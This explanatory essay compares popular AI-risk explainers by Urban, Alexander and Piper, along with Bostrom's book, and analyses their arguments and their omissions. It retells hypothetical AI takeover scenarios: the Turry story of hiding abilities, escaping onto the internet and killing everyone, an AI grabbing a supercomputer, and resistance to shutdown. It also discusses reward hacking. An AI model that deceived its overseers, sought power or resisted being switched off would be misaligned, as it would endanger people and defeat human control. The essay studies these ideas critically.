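# AI risk explainers for general readers, 2014–2019: what the popular essays and FAQs asked, answered and assumed

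## What were these essays, and who wrote them for whom?

Between 2014 and 2019 a handful of bloggers and journalists wrote long explanations, for readers without technical training, of why advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might endanger humanity. The worry dates back at least to 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that if a machine became cleverer than any person, it could design still cleverer machines and far surpass human intelligence. But the literature was still small in 2014. Miles Brundage recalled in *Taking superintelligence seriously* (2015) that it consisted mostly of conference papers, edited volumes and a few journalistic books. The bloggers and journalists brought the argument to popular websites and tried to answer the objections that newcomers raise first.

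Three essays form the core of this literature. Tim Urban's *The AI Revolution* (2015) ran in two parts on his blog, Wait But Why. Scott Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016) appeared on LessWrong, a discussion forum about reasoning and AI. Kelsey Piper's *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity* (2018) appeared in the American news outlet Vox. All three broadly argue that people may one day build a machine far more capable than themselves, that such a machine could destroy them without malice, and that research into preventing this should start early. They differ a good deal in style and intended audience.

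### The three core essays and their shorter relatives

Urban founded Wait But Why with Andrew Finn in 2013, according to the start-up investor Y Combinator (2018), which interviewed him for its podcast. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, describes the blog as quirky and popular, with stick-figure drawings, and lists Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg among its fans. Urban published the first part of the AI series on 22 January 2015 and the second later that month. A reader who advertised a shortened version on Product Hunt, a site for announcing new products, put the two parts at 23,532 words, or about an hour and a half of reading.

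Urban writes as a layman who has just changed his mind. He says in a note at the start of the first part that the post took three weeks because he could not believe what he was reading. In the second part he lists the doubts he began with: why people would design a robot that could hurt them, why they could not cut its power, and why a robot would want anything at all. He answers them largely through a short story about Turry, a handwriting machine that kills everyone on Earth to write more greeting notes. Digressions on nanotechnology, machine consciousness and the absence of visible aliens appear in blue boxes, and the footnotes contain jokes. His stated aim is the fairly modest one of moving readers out of what he calls the "I Like to Think About Other Things Camp" and into any of the camps that experts occupy, including total uncertainty.

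Alexander's FAQ, dated 20 September 2016, has no story or pictures. It has 23 numbered questions under six main headings, nested as deep as 2.1.2.1, and is roughly a third of Urban's length. The questioner is a doubter who meets each answer with a better objection, proposing to lock the machine away, test it while it is still weak, or give it rules. This format suits readers who like arguing or want to skip to a particular objection, but they need more patience with thought experiments and arithmetic than Urban's readers do. Alexander calculates, for instance, how quickly breakthroughs would come if each made an AI researcher ten per cent faster. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, had already published similar FAQs, which are the obvious model for his.

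Piper's article came out on 21 December 2018 in Future Perfect, a section of Vox that covers high-impact causes (CHAI, 2018). CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, and two of its researchers appear in the article. The article has nine questions, from what AI is to how worried the reader should be, and is the shortest of the three at around 5,000 words. It reads like a newspaper explainer, with quotations, named researchers and rival op-eds set side by side. Piper writes for a reader who has seen an alarming remark by Stephen Hawking or Musk in a headline, and in her second paragraph she guesses that the reader's reaction is "Wait, what?" She had taken a similar approach seven weeks earlier in *Why Elon Musk fears artificial intelligence* (2018).

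Shorter explainers appeared in the same years. Sam Altman, who then ran Y Combinator and soon afterwards helped found OpenAI, posted *Machine intelligence, part 1* in 2015. He had meant to write only about remedies, but readers of his drafts made it clear that he first had to explain why anyone should be afraid. The philosopher Nick Bostrom answered common questions on a page for the Oxford Martin School, and Lyle Cantor and Michael Cohen each wrote an introductory essay.

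| Author | Outlet and date | Form | Approximate length | Reader in mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | Wait But Why, January 2015 | Illustrated first-person narrative in two parts | 23,500 words | Someone who has never thought about the subject |
| Altman | Personal blog, 2015 | Short opinion post, first of two | 1,000 words | Technology readers who think the danger far off |
| Alexander | LessWrong, September 2016 | Numbered FAQ | 7,500 words | A sceptic who wants each objection answered |
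| Piper | Vox, December 2018 | Nine-question news explainer | 5,000 words | A news reader who has met the famous warnings |

### Bostrom's book and the famous warnings

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* directly prompted most of this writing. Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, and the book is a dense academic work. Brundage sets out the stages of its argument in his review.

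Bostrom first surveys the ways something much more intelligent than people might come about, including faster copies of human brains and genetic enhancement, and concludes that AI is the most likely. He then asks how quickly an AI might improve. He treats the growth of a system's intelligence as the effort that goes into improving it ("optimization power") divided by the difficulty of improving it ("recalcitrance"). At some "crossover point" the system itself might supply most of the effort. Each gain would then increase the effort behind the next one, and growth could become very rapid. A project in that position might get far enough ahead of its rivals to impose its goals on the world, whatever those goals were.

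The book argues from two further claims that this prospect is dangerous. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a brilliant machine's only goal might be to count blades of grass. The instrumental convergence thesis is that machines with very different final goals would tend to pursue the same few intermediate goals, such as survival, acquiring resources and protecting the final goal itself. Together, these claims suggest that a powerful machine would be a threat by default unless its designers chose its goals very carefully. The rest of the book looks for ways to do this and finds problems with most of them.

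Brundage thought the book refuted what Bostrom calls the "null hypothesis", that nobody needs to take these risks seriously yet. He did not think it settled how fast a machine could improve, and he cites three doubters. The economist Robin Hanson argued that innovation is spread over so many people and places that no single project could advance faster than the rest of the world. Katja Grace, a researcher who wrote a commentary on the book, found little evidence that spending more on a technology reliably speeds it up, which weakens the ratio on which Bostrom's intelligence explosion depends. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, suspected that growing complexity might limit machines in the same way as humans. Neither Alexander nor Piper mentions any of the three, though Piper quotes other sceptics.

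The subject needed warnings from famous people, as well as an academic book, to reach Vox. Hawking said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", Musk spoke of "summoning the demon", and Bill Gates said he did not understand why some people were unconcerned. Urban and Alexander quote all three men, Piper quotes Hawking and Musk, and each essay uses the quotations to show readers that the subject is respectable. The warnings also provoked many rebuttals. Brundage complained of op-eds that dismissed the whole concern by pointing out how limited current programs were, whereas Bostrom had argued that the safety problem is hard enough to deserve serious research now, even if highly intelligent machines are decades away. One op-ed on Brundage's list, published in *Business Insider* and dated 21 January 2015, the day before Urban's first part, gave seven reasons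 why Musk was wrong about killer robots.

These authorities were less independent of one another than they appear in a list of quotations. Gates and Musk had both recommended Bostrom's book. Musk had given $10 million for research on the problem, and Brundage reports that $1.5 million of it was to go to a centre under Bostrom. Alexander cites the gift as evidence of Musk's concern without mentioning where that part of it was to go. These connections don't make the warnings wrong, but counting Bostrom, Gates and Musk as three independent sources overstates how much support the warnings had.

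AlphaGo helps explain only the second essay. In March 2016 the program, from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. Alexander, writing six months later, relies heavily on the match (and dates it to April in one place and March in another). By his account, the best Go program of 1997 won a prize for beating an eleven-year-old with a large handicap in its favour, and as late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game. The match gave him a real case, which Urban did not have, of a machine going from mediocre to superhuman faster than onlookers expected. By the end of 2018 Piper could cite a wider range of results, the most recent being DeepMind's progress in predicting how proteins fold, from a conference held that month.

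### What each author took from Bostrom

Alexander is the most open about drawing on Bostrom's book. He says his explanations are "loosely adapted" from it, and he mentions its concluding theme, philosophy with a deadline, when he discusses what people should do. His argument also largely follows Bostrom's order, from speed to danger to remedies. In the section on speed, he reworks a comparison that Bostrom took from Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of MIRI. Bostrom suggested that the gap between a village idiot and Einstein is probably smaller than the gap between Einstein and a superintelligence. Alexander puts the idiot and Einstein close together on a scale that climbs from flatworms through rats and chimps, so a machine that reaches the idiot's level soon passes Einstein's. Most of the illustrations are Alexander's own. He asks what would happen if somebody moved a human-level program from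 AlphaGo's hardware to a Chinese supercomputer two hundred times as powerful, and he offers the anonymous inventor of Bitcoin as proof that one post on an internet forum can earn a fortune. He cites the computer scientist Steve Omohundro for the claim that machines would resist being switched off.

Urban took even more from Bostrom, but he also drew on other sources. The second part of his essay borrows Bostrom's sparrows who adopt an owl, his terms for the stages of a machine's takeover, and his picture of inventions as marbles drawn from an urn, one of which may be fatal. Turry's story in effect dramatises those stages, as the machine hides its abilities, escapes onto the internet and then strikes. The hopeful half of the essay draws on Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, who expected human-level machines by 2029 and a merger of people and machines by 2045. Urban's reading list recommends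 books by Bostrom, Kurzweil and the journalist James Barrat, then some thirty other works, including several by sceptics such as Gary Marcus and Hubert Dreyfus. He had read a lot for a blog post, but specialists' corrections came afterwards. Eric Drexler, who coined the term "gray goo" for runaway self-copying nanobots, emailed Urban to say that this scenario belonged with the zombies, and Urban added the remark to the post.

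Piper relies least on Bostrom. She gives his book a paragraph in her history of the worry and later describes his institute's research on policy. Her explanation of why a machine might do harm rests on Omohundro's paper and on a list by Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher, of real programs that followed their instructions literally but didn't do what was intended. She also draws on Rosie Campbell of CHAI, who connected the danger to present-day problems such as biased predictions about which prisoners will reoffend. Alexander and Urban argue mainly from what an imaginary machine would do. Piper was writing four years after Bostrom, and her article reflects the machine-learning research done in between.

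Agreement among the core essays is weak evidence for their argument, because two of them are popular versions of the same book and the third draws on the same older sources as that book. The essays are useful for how they explain the argument and which parts of it they defend.

### Who read them, and who had a stake

Nobody has good figures for the readership. By the time Urban's second part appeared, the first had about 22,000 shares on social media, and one early admirer guessed at hundreds of thousands of views. Shares are a poor measure of readership because people share things they have not finished, and this essay takes ninety minutes to read. Y Combinator wrote in 2018 that people had read Urban's posts "millions of times", but that total also covers his posts on Musk and on the search for aliens. In *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence* (2015), Luke Muehlhauser, who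 had led MIRI, judged that the two parts were probably among the most-read introductions to the topic since Kurzweil's book a decade earlier. He followed the field closely, and his guess may well be right.

A record of recommendations does survive. Melody Guan (2015), writing for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, called Urban's series "a perfect primer for the layperson". A LessWrong user called Alexander's FAQ a personal "go-to" for explaining the basics, and dozens of later posts and comments on the forum and its sister site link to it. The EA Handbook (2020), an introductory course of readings for effective altruists, included Piper's article as a chapter. All of these recommendations come from people who were already convinced and were looking for something to hand to others. They are good evidence that insiders found the essays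 sound, but very little evidence about the general public. An experiment on readers in 2016 is a better guide to that.

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and time can do the most good, is also relevant to the question of interests because it treats AI risk as one of its main causes. Piper founded the movement's Stanford branch as a student, before joining Vox in September 2018, according to the EA Forum. Vox's author page for Piper describes her section as inspired by effective altruism and partly funded by foundations and individual donors, with editorial decisions kept separate from fundraising. Vox also promises there that writers will disclose relevant donations. Piper does so in her article, noting in brackets that she gave money in 2017 and 2018 to MIRI, which she describes as the longest-established organisation in technical AI safety.

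That disclosure is the clearest in the three essays. Without it, readers of a news site might not have guessed that the writer had a settled view of the cause. It does not suggest that she stood to gain, since donors to a charity get nothing back. Alexander closes by directing readers to the websites of three organisations, including MIRI, and says openly that efforts like Bostrom's book are meant to help the field grow. Urban later worked with Musk on a post about SpaceX, and an advertisement for that post now appears at the foot of his AI essay.

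### The vocabulary of the essays

The essays use a small set of technical terms, and not always in the same way. Narrow AI is a program that does one kind of task, such as playing chess or planning a route. Human-level AI is a system about as capable as a person across most mental tasks. It is usually called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, though Piper uses "general AI" for systems that can surpass people in many fields. A superintelligence is a mind much more capable than any human in nearly every field. The takeoff is the transition from human-level AI to superintelligence. A slow takeoff lasts decades and a fast one lasts days or weeks, though Urban, following Bostrom, allows for a fast one within minutes. The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the design of AI and each gain speeds up the next.

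Instrumental goals are aims that help with almost any final goal, such as staying switched on or gaining resources. Specification gaming means meeting the letter of a stated goal or score while missing what the makers wanted. In Piper's simplest example, a program meant to play a video game well tampers with the scoring instead. In systems that learn from rewards, researchers also call this reward hacking. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend. Urban and Alexander also use an older phrase, "Friendly AI", in which "friendly" describes the machine's effect on people, not its personality. An existential risk is a danger of permanent ruin for all humanity, which in these essays nearly always means extinction.

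Comparing the essays with later machines requires two more terms. A language model is a system trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next, then trained further to follow instructions. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. A system with a time horizon of one hour at a 50 per cent success rate completes about half of the tasks that take such a person an hour.

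## Which questions did they choose to answer, and which did they leave out?

The three core essays answer many of the same doubts, but only two list them. Alexander's *Superintelligence FAQ* has 23 numbered headings, and Piper's essay has nine. Urban puts the five doubts he began with into one paragraph, about halfway through his second part, where he explains why films about evil robots never convinced him. Two are about precautions (building in safeguards and cutting the power), and the other three are about why a machine would do harm at all. After his story about Turry, a note-writing machine that kills everyone, he guesses the reader's next questions, such as when Turry learned nanotechnology, and answers those too.

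The table below compares how the essays treat eight common objections. "Asked" means the author poses the objection as a heading or, for Urban, as one of his five doubts. "In the text" means the author answers the objection without posing it as a separate question. The numbers are the authors' own. The Urban column covers his second part, on the danger. The coding is this report's, and another reader might classify an entry or two differently.

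| Objection | Urban | Alexander | Piper |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is science fiction | In the text | Asked (1.1) | In the text (introduction, 9) |
| It is too early to worry | In the text | Asked (2) | In the text (2) |
| Machines only do what they are told | Asked | Asked (4) | In the text (1, 3) |
| A clever machine would know better | In the text | Asked (4.1) | In the text (8) |
| Switch it off | Asked | Asked (5.1) | Asked (5) |
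| Lock it away | In the text | Asked (3.2) | In the text (5) |
| Give it rules | In the text | Asked (5.3) | Absent |
| Other problems matter more | In the text | Absent | Asked (7) |

Alexander gives every objection a heading except the last, that malaria or poverty should come first even if the danger is real. He comes closest to it when he quotes the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, but he treats the comparison as a point about timing. He imagines 100 colonists whose numbers double every twenty years on a planet with room for ten billion, and calculates that if they wait until Mars is three-quarters full, they will have six years left to act. (At that rate they would have about eight.) This is a good answer to someone who wants to wait, but it doesn't address which problem should come first.

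Piper does not discuss rules for AI, such as the novelist Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. This may be because the systems she describes learn their behaviour from data, so there is no obvious place to write a rule.

### How the questions divide

Sorting the questions by subject shows where each author expected resistance. In the next table, each question counts once, under the subject that takes up most of its answer. Capability covers how soon and how quickly machines might surpass people, and what they could then do. Motive covers why a machine might do harm. Remedies covers the precautions a machine's makers could take. Policy covers what society should do or prioritize, including how much research to fund. Background covers definitions, history and the names of people worried about AI.

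| Subject | Urban's five doubts | Alexander's 23 headings | Piper's nine questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Capability | 0 | 10 | 1 |
| Motive | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Remedies | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Policy | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Alexander focuses mostly on capability and remedies. Six of his ten capability questions concern the speed of takeoff, and the other four ask what a single machine could do against all of humanity. He answers his one policy question, "what do we do about it?", mostly by discussing mathematics and philosophy, and he gives governments no role. He lists four research problems: how a program could check that it will keep its goals after rewriting itself, how programs can prove statements about themselves, how to reward a machine without teaching it to tamper with the reward, and how a machine could learn human values.

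Three of Piper's nine questions are about what people are doing or ought to do. With so few questions, classifying one differently can noticeably change the proportions. Her third question, on how exactly AI could wipe us out, is hard to classify. It sounds like a question about capability, but it counts here under motive because her answer is about goals, apart from one short scenario in which a machine releases a biological weapon so that it can use all the world's computers for a calculation.

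The zeros in Urban's column are misleading because his five doubts leave out his largest subjects. He organises the second part around two other questions, when superintelligence will arrive and whether it will bring extinction or immortality, and spends thousands of words on them before reaching the doubts.

The background questions are meant to make the worry respectable. Alexander answers the charge that it is science fiction by pointing out that DeepMind made an AI ethics board a condition of its $400 million sale to Google. Piper goes further back, quoting Alan Turing's expectation that machines would at some stage take control, and then unpublished notes by I. J. Good. In a 1965 paper, Good had written that human survival depended on building an ultra-intelligent machine early. Shortly before he died in 2009, he wrote, in the third person, that he now suspected "survival" should be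 replaced by "extinction". The story shows that the fear is much older than Musk's remarks about demons, though not that Good was right either time.

Neither Alexander nor Piper gives a heading to the question of why informed people disagree. One reader of Alexander's FAQ asked in the comments for a seventh section on why very smart people in high places say there is no problem. Piper partly answers this two years later. She reports the pessimists' view that programs still need huge amounts of structured data and work only in carefully chosen conditions, and she mentions the disappointing record of self-driving cars. But these are only reasons to think that powerful AI is far off. She quotes Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, to show that even a sceptic favours precautions, but she doesn't explain why he thinks an uprising is so unlikely.

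### What changed between 2015 and 2018

Nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, was the biggest topic that later explainers dropped. Urban explains it by imagining a giant whose head reaches the International Space Station and who has to build intricate objects out of pieces ranging in size from a grain of sand to an eyeball. He then moves to nanobots that repair ageing cells, machines that replace the heart, and Kurzweil's hope that people will eventually become wholly artificial and stop dying. None of this appears in Alexander's 2016 FAQ, which came well before Piper's article.

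The later essays are easier to defend without Urban's nanobots. His machine uses them to kill everyone with toxic gas, and a reader who doubts the nanobots may well doubt the danger. Alexander's machine spreads through ordinary computers and threatens people with their own nuclear weapons. But the later essays also left out Urban's passages on immortality, which showed why people might be tempted to hurry, and put nothing in their place. Urban feels that temptation himself. At the end he says he wants humanity to be extremely careful, then admits he would hate to die just before someone cures death. Alexander barely discusses benefits, beyond using a cure for cancer as his running example. Piper gives them a short, sensible passage that quotes DeepMind on climate change and healthcare, but it is unlikely to tempt anyone to be reckless.

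Piper's clearest addition is her seventh question, whether AI is really likelier to kill us all than climate change. She grants that climate forecasts are firmer, that climate change could kill hundreds of millions of people, with the poor suffering most, and that people know better which policies would help. But she says most AI experts think their field poses a much larger risk of total extinction, because analysts of such risks consider climate change unlikely to kill everyone. She cites no survey for this. The question's wording also favors the case for AI as the larger risk, since it makes extinction the only measure. Somebody who weighs a likely catastrophe against a much less certain extinction could reasonably put climate first, and the essay doesn't explain how to compare the two. Piper falls back on the argument that research should start while so much remains uncertain, which is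 easier to accept because it doesn't depend on AI being the greater risk.

Piper also brings in algorithmic bias, the tendency of a program to treat some groups unfairly, through Rosie Campbell's comparison between biased predictions of reoffending and the larger danger from advanced systems. The comparison works only up to a point, because the crime predictor copies a pattern in data from a criminal justice system biased against black and poor people, whereas a program that hacks its video-game score has found a shortcut its makers never thought of. Better data would not obviously fix the second problem. Piper uses bias only as an illustration, and she later remarks that some companies' safety teams work only on fairness and neglect the risks from advanced systems.

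Two other points that Piper makes in 2018 had appeared in earlier explainers. The first is that everyone is at the mercy of the least cautious developer. Alexander had already imagined twenty responsible teams that keep their superintelligences locked in caves and a twenty-first that is a little less responsible, and Urban had described rivals racing to be first and leaving safety for later. Piper adds names, including Google, OpenAI, Russia and China, and says that the subject becomes political at this point. The second is that few people work on the problem. Alexander counted a few dozen researchers with a few million dollars between them, and Piper cites an estimate of about 50 people working full time on technical safety. The two figures may not cover the same people, but they don't suggest rapid growth.

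### What is missing, and what is only thin

The essays do address deliberate misuse. Urban calls it the Jafar Scenario, after the villain who gets hold of the genie in Disney's *Aladdin*, and imagines a terrorist group or North Korea building the first superintelligence. He sets it aside because, he reports, most experts think bad people would have as much trouble containing the machine as good people would. Alexander's imagined doubter raises the subject twice, arguing that if an enemy government asks a machine for superweapons, the problem is the government. In section 5.5, Alexander points out that an AI that did exactly what Google's chief executive wanted would give one person a great deal of power. His ideal machine would have its own moral sense and could refuse such orders. Piper says only that Bostrom's institute has published research on malicious uses.

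Urban's reason for moving on applies only to a machine that nobody can control. A weaker system that obeys its user could still help a criminal, but none of the essays considers this case at any length. A commenter on Alexander's FAQ saw part of the problem, arguing that if an AI can hack into a missile base, so can a person, perhaps with an AI's help, and that people have a long history of killing each other.

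Jobs get even less space. Urban mentions soaring unemployment in a clause and says that extinction is the only thing worth obsessing over. In a footnote he adds that a world with superintelligence would probably be rich enough to support people without work. He also repeats Bostrom's suggestion that everyone would be owed a share of the wealth, since everyone bears the risk of creating it. Alexander says nothing about employment. Piper mentions engineers who automate other people's jobs only to suggest that they might automate their own.

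Of the three essays, Urban's describes training most fully, in its story about Turry. Turry writes a note, photographs it, compares the photograph with thousands of handwriting samples and receives a rating of good or bad, which she uses to improve. Yet when Urban explains a machine's motivation, he says it is whatever people programmed it to be. Alexander also writes almost entirely about commands and programs, and mentions learning from rewards only in his list of research problems. Piper explains that researchers once described the edges of objects to vision programs by hand and now let the system learn such things for itself. She adds that the goal a system learns in training may differ from the one its makers had in mind. But she doesn't explain how the learning works, so a reader might still wonder why the makers can't look inside the system and check which goal it learned.

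Only Urban discusses the moral status of machines, meaning whether people could wrong them. In one of his blue boxes, he asks whether shutting down a trillion simulated human minds would be like closing a laptop or like genocide, and says that ethicists call the worry "mind crime". He then puts the question aside because it doesn't affect the danger to humans, which is a fair reason in an essay about that danger. Alexander and Piper discuss switching machines off without asking whether this could harm the machines.

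The essays give little advice to the readers they convince. Urban invites them to talk about the issue. Alexander sends them to the websites of three research organisations, and Piper concludes that "we should definitely be doing our homework", where "we" seems to mean researchers and governments. Piper does the most to show that public policy is lacking. She quotes a review of the field which found that public policy on human-level AI could be said not to exist, and she notes that the American government has no department for AI. But none of the three writers proposes a law or treaty, so the essays offer more to a prospective researcher than to an ordinary voter. This is partly understandable, since a writer who has spent thousands of words persuading people that a problem exists may not want to lose them by arguing for a particular bill.

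### Other question lists of the same years

Shorter lists from the same circle show which of these gaps were the author's choice. Bostrom's interview for the Oxford Martin School, a research institute at Oxford, has eight questions. Several are familiar, including whether a superintelligence would be evil and whether people could pull the plug. He also explains that films are a poor guide to AI risk because they need human heroes and a machine with a fatal flaw, so nobody makes one in which nothing unusual happens until everyone is suddenly dead.

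Bostrom also considers whether people should stop building AI, a question that none of the core essays uses as a heading. He calls it "somewhat idle", because many separate fields have strong incentives to keep making small advances and nobody is going to halt them all. Urban says much the same in passing, that too many parties are at work for anyone to stop them. The Oxford Martin School interview ends by answering a question about control with a bleak picture of humanity as a school bus full of quarrelling children, accelerating down a mountain road with no one in the driver's seat. It too gives the reader nothing to do.

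The Future of Life Institute's *AI FAQ* (2015) appeared between Urban's essay and Alexander's, and its 16 questions cover a wider range than those of any core essay. It was partly meant to explain the institute's earlier open letters on AI research and autonomous weapons, so weapons affect some of its answers. When the question is whether people could just unplug a dangerous system, the FAQ first answers that the makers of a military system would design it to be hard to unplug. This reason is simpler than a machine's interest in its own survival, and it doesn't require superintelligence. The FAQ's example of a benign goal with bad results is reducing traffic in San Francisco. Closing every bridge into the city from five to ten in the morning would reduce congestion but defeat the purpose of reducing it.

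The same FAQ asks whether talk of superintelligence distracts people from AI's use in surveillance, on the battlefield and in the economy. This objection is harder to answer than Piper's comparison with climate change, because it comes from people who already worry about AI and compete for the same press coverage and grants. The Future of Life Institute replies that both kinds of work are very important and that research on superintelligence may take decades, but it doesn't say how to divide money or attention between them.

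The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI*, an undated page that recommends talks from a 2017 conference, covers myths about timing, how divided the experts are, and the danger itself. It argues that consciousness is irrelevant to risk, since someone hit by a driverless car will not care whether the car has feelings. It also makes a modest argument for safety research, one that would have suited the core essays well. People insure their homes without expecting a fire, so a small investment in safety is justified as long as the risk is not negligible.

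These lists share material as well as authors and friends. The myths page and Piper both use the example of an anthill flooded by a hydroelectric project, which Piper quotes from Hawking. Both also tell how Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. The myths page also recommends Urban's essay. The writers had learned from one another which questions to expect, so the overlap between their lists is poor evidence of what the public was asking. The Future of Life Institute says that even the experts disagree about jobs and autonomous weapons. It asks readers whether they would like a jobless society of leisure and what career advice they would give today's children, but doesn't answer either question itself.

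## How did they explain that a machine could be dangerous without being evil?

The core essays all reject the film version of the danger, in which a machine wakes up, resents its makers and turns on them. Urban tells his readers flatly that nobody who warns about AI is talking about that. The three authors share a different argument, which needs no malice. None of them lays it out in steps, but it comes down to four premises:

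1. An advanced AI system will pursue a goal that its makers gave it.
2. That goal will leave out most of what people value.
3. Resources and survival help with almost any goal, so the system will have a reason to seek both.
4. The system will become capable enough to get them, even if people object.

If all four premises are true, the system will take what it needs and harm whoever is in the way, with neither malice nor concern for them. If the fourth is false, the system is only a nuisance. If the second is false because the goal includes what people care about, people might be glad to see the system gain resources.

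The table shows how each author supports each premise. "Argued" means the author gives a reason to think the premise is true in general, and "illustrated" means the author mainly shows what would happen if it were true.

| Premise | Urban | Alexander | Piper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. It pursues its makers' goal | Mostly asserted, with a comparison to spiders | Argued by analogy with contraception | Asserted, with a qualification about training |
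| 2. The goal leaves out most values | Illustrated with wishes that go wrong | Argued through "cure cancer" | Argued from recorded cases |
| 3. Resources and survival help | Argued from ordinary human behaviour | Argued from arithmetic and Omohundro | Argued from Omohundro |
| 4. It becomes capable enough | Argued in his first part, illustrated in his second | Argued at length | Argued briefly, with the harm only illustrated |

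The first premise gets the least support. Urban cites Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that intelligence doesn't determine goals, then treats doubts about it as anthropomorphism, the mistake of reading human traits into things that aren't human. He says that people get over their old ambitions but computers don't. Alexander has a better argument. Evolution gave people a sex drive because it led them to reproduce, and people understand this but use contraception anyway. Similarly, a machine could understand what its programmers meant and still do only what they wrote.

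Alexander's analogy with evolution is a good answer to readers who think a clever machine would know better, but it proves more than he wants. Evolution, the maker in the analogy, failed to pass on its goal, so a machine might also end up with a goal that its makers never gave it. (Urban runs into the same difficulty by saying the opposite, that the core final goal of a human being is to pass on genes.) Piper's wording is safer, because she says that systems pursue whatever goal they learned in training. The argument still works with her wording, because it needs a system whose goal omits most of what people value, and it matters little whether the makers wrote that goal badly or the training produced a different one.

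### Turry's missing month

In Urban's story, a fifteen-person start-up called Robotica builds Turry to produce marketing cards that look handwritten. Its goal begins, "Write and test as many notes as you can, as quickly as you can". Turry gets better at the task, and then at improving itself. When the engineers ask what would help, Turry requests a wider sample of casual English to learn slang. The quickest source is the internet. Company rules forbid connecting a self-learning system to it, but competitors are racing to be first, so the engineers connect Turry for an hour. A month later they smell something odd and die within minutes, and everyone else is dead by the end of the day. Turry then converts much of the Earth into solar panels, paper, pens and more Turrys, and sends out probes to do the same on other planets.

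Urban later explains the killing by two motives that follow from Turry's original goal. People might destroy or reprogram the machine, and either would mean fewer notes. They are also a handy source of atoms, and he compares using them to making a salad out of lettuce. Even without setting out to kill anyone, Turry could do so by covering the planet with solar panels. Its goal is the same at the end as at the beginning, and it never turns evil in the story.

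The story gives much less support to the fourth premise, because Urban barely explains how Turry gains its powers. He says only that the engineers had tried something new in its self-improvement code, which worked unusually well. He later adds details to the plot, such as hacked servers and strangers tricked into delivering DNA to laboratories. But these are things a superintelligence might do, and they are no reason to believe that a handwriting machine could become one. He argues for that in the first part of the series, based on the accelerating pace of technology.

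Urban says that avoiding anthropomorphism will be a theme of the essay, but he then calls the machine "she" and has her play dumb and play nice. This makes the story livelier, but some readers may come away picturing a cunning character with a secret, much like the film villain he wanted to replace.

He illustrates the second premise separately, with a series of wishes. A machine told to make people happy puts electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. One told to make them smile paralyses their faces, and one told to end hunger kills everyone. These examples are memorable, but they all depend on the machine taking its instructions literally, which real systems need not do. They also don't explain why an intelligent programmer would give such an order.

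### Curing cancer and calculating pi

Alexander uses the example of a machine built to cure cancer. Its programmers can't list the steps, because anyone who knew them could cure cancer without the machine. They have to give the system a goal and a way to choose between plans. One line of research might be very likely to cure half of all cancers, and another might have a moderate chance of curing 90 per cent. To compare them, the system has to weigh how much cancer each plan removes, how quickly and how surely. If those are its only criteria, launching the world's nuclear missiles scores higher than any medicine, because killing everyone would quickly and surely eliminate all cancer.

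The programmers in this example are not especially careless, because people bring thousands of other considerations to a task without noticing them, and so don't think to write them down. The details of the example are less convincing. The missiles would have to kill everybody, since radiation would give many survivors cancer. Medical researchers would also surely tell their machine to count living patients. Alexander expects this last objection, and later discusses several fixes that he thinks would fail.

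Alexander's other example, about the third premise, depends on the difference between closed-ended and open-ended goals. A closed-ended goal has a clear finish, such as finding the first hundred digits of pi. An open-ended goal is to do as much of something as possible, such as finding as many digits as the machine can in a year. Suppose a machine with the second goal can calculate one trillion digits on its own hardware. It could instead spend a month trying to seize TaihuLight, then the world's fastest supercomputer, which runs two hundred times as fast. Alexander compares two hundred trillion digits with one trillion and concludes that the attempt is worth making, even though it might fail.

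Alexander slightly overstates how many digits the machine could calculate if it succeeded, since a month's delay leaves time for only about 183 trillion. But his conclusion holds even if success is very unlikely. If the machine loses only the month when it fails, the attempt raises the expected number of digits whenever the chance of success is better than about 1 in 2,200. If people respond to failure by switching the machine off, so that it gets no digits, the chance still needs to be only about 1 in 180. Alexander then uses the same reasoning to argue that controlling every computer would be better than controlling one, and that controlling human civilisation would be better still, because people could build more computers.

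This is the clearest reasoning in the three essays about how a harmless goal could lead to a grab for power. It doesn't require the machine to have feelings, but it does require a condition missing from the four premises, that the goal has no natural stopping point. A machine built to calculate only the first hundred digits would gain almost nothing from a supercomputer. Alexander warns against giving a superintelligence an open-ended goal, but he doesn't show that its makers are likely to do so.

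To suggest how a machine could do harm by accident, Piper imagines one whose task is to estimate a number with high confidence. The machine can always gain a little more confidence, even though the task sounds finite, so it releases a biological weapon to free the world's computers for its calculation. A fixed target, such as 99 per cent, would remove much of the motive. Piper tells the story in three sentences and doesn't explain how the machine would make the weapon, so the story doesn't support the fourth premise.

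### From examples to a general rule

Alexander and Piper both use Steve Omohundro's work to generalise from cases like these. *The Basic AI Drives*, which Piper dates to 2009, contains an early version of Bostrom's instrumental convergence argument. Alexander lists three instrumental goals: surviving, keeping the current goal and gaining power. Piper lists acquiring resources, becoming more efficient, and resisting attempts to modify the system or turn it off. Urban reaches much the same conclusion from everyday life. People wear seat belts and take antibiotics because they can't achieve much once they are dead, and they cut their hair without considering the hairs.

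Piper explains Omohundro's reasoning with a chess program. The program takes an opponent's piece because that helps it win. It would also help the program to improve how it evaluates moves, get more computing power, or stop someone from switching off the computer mid-game, and nobody would need to program in a desire for power for it to take any of these steps.

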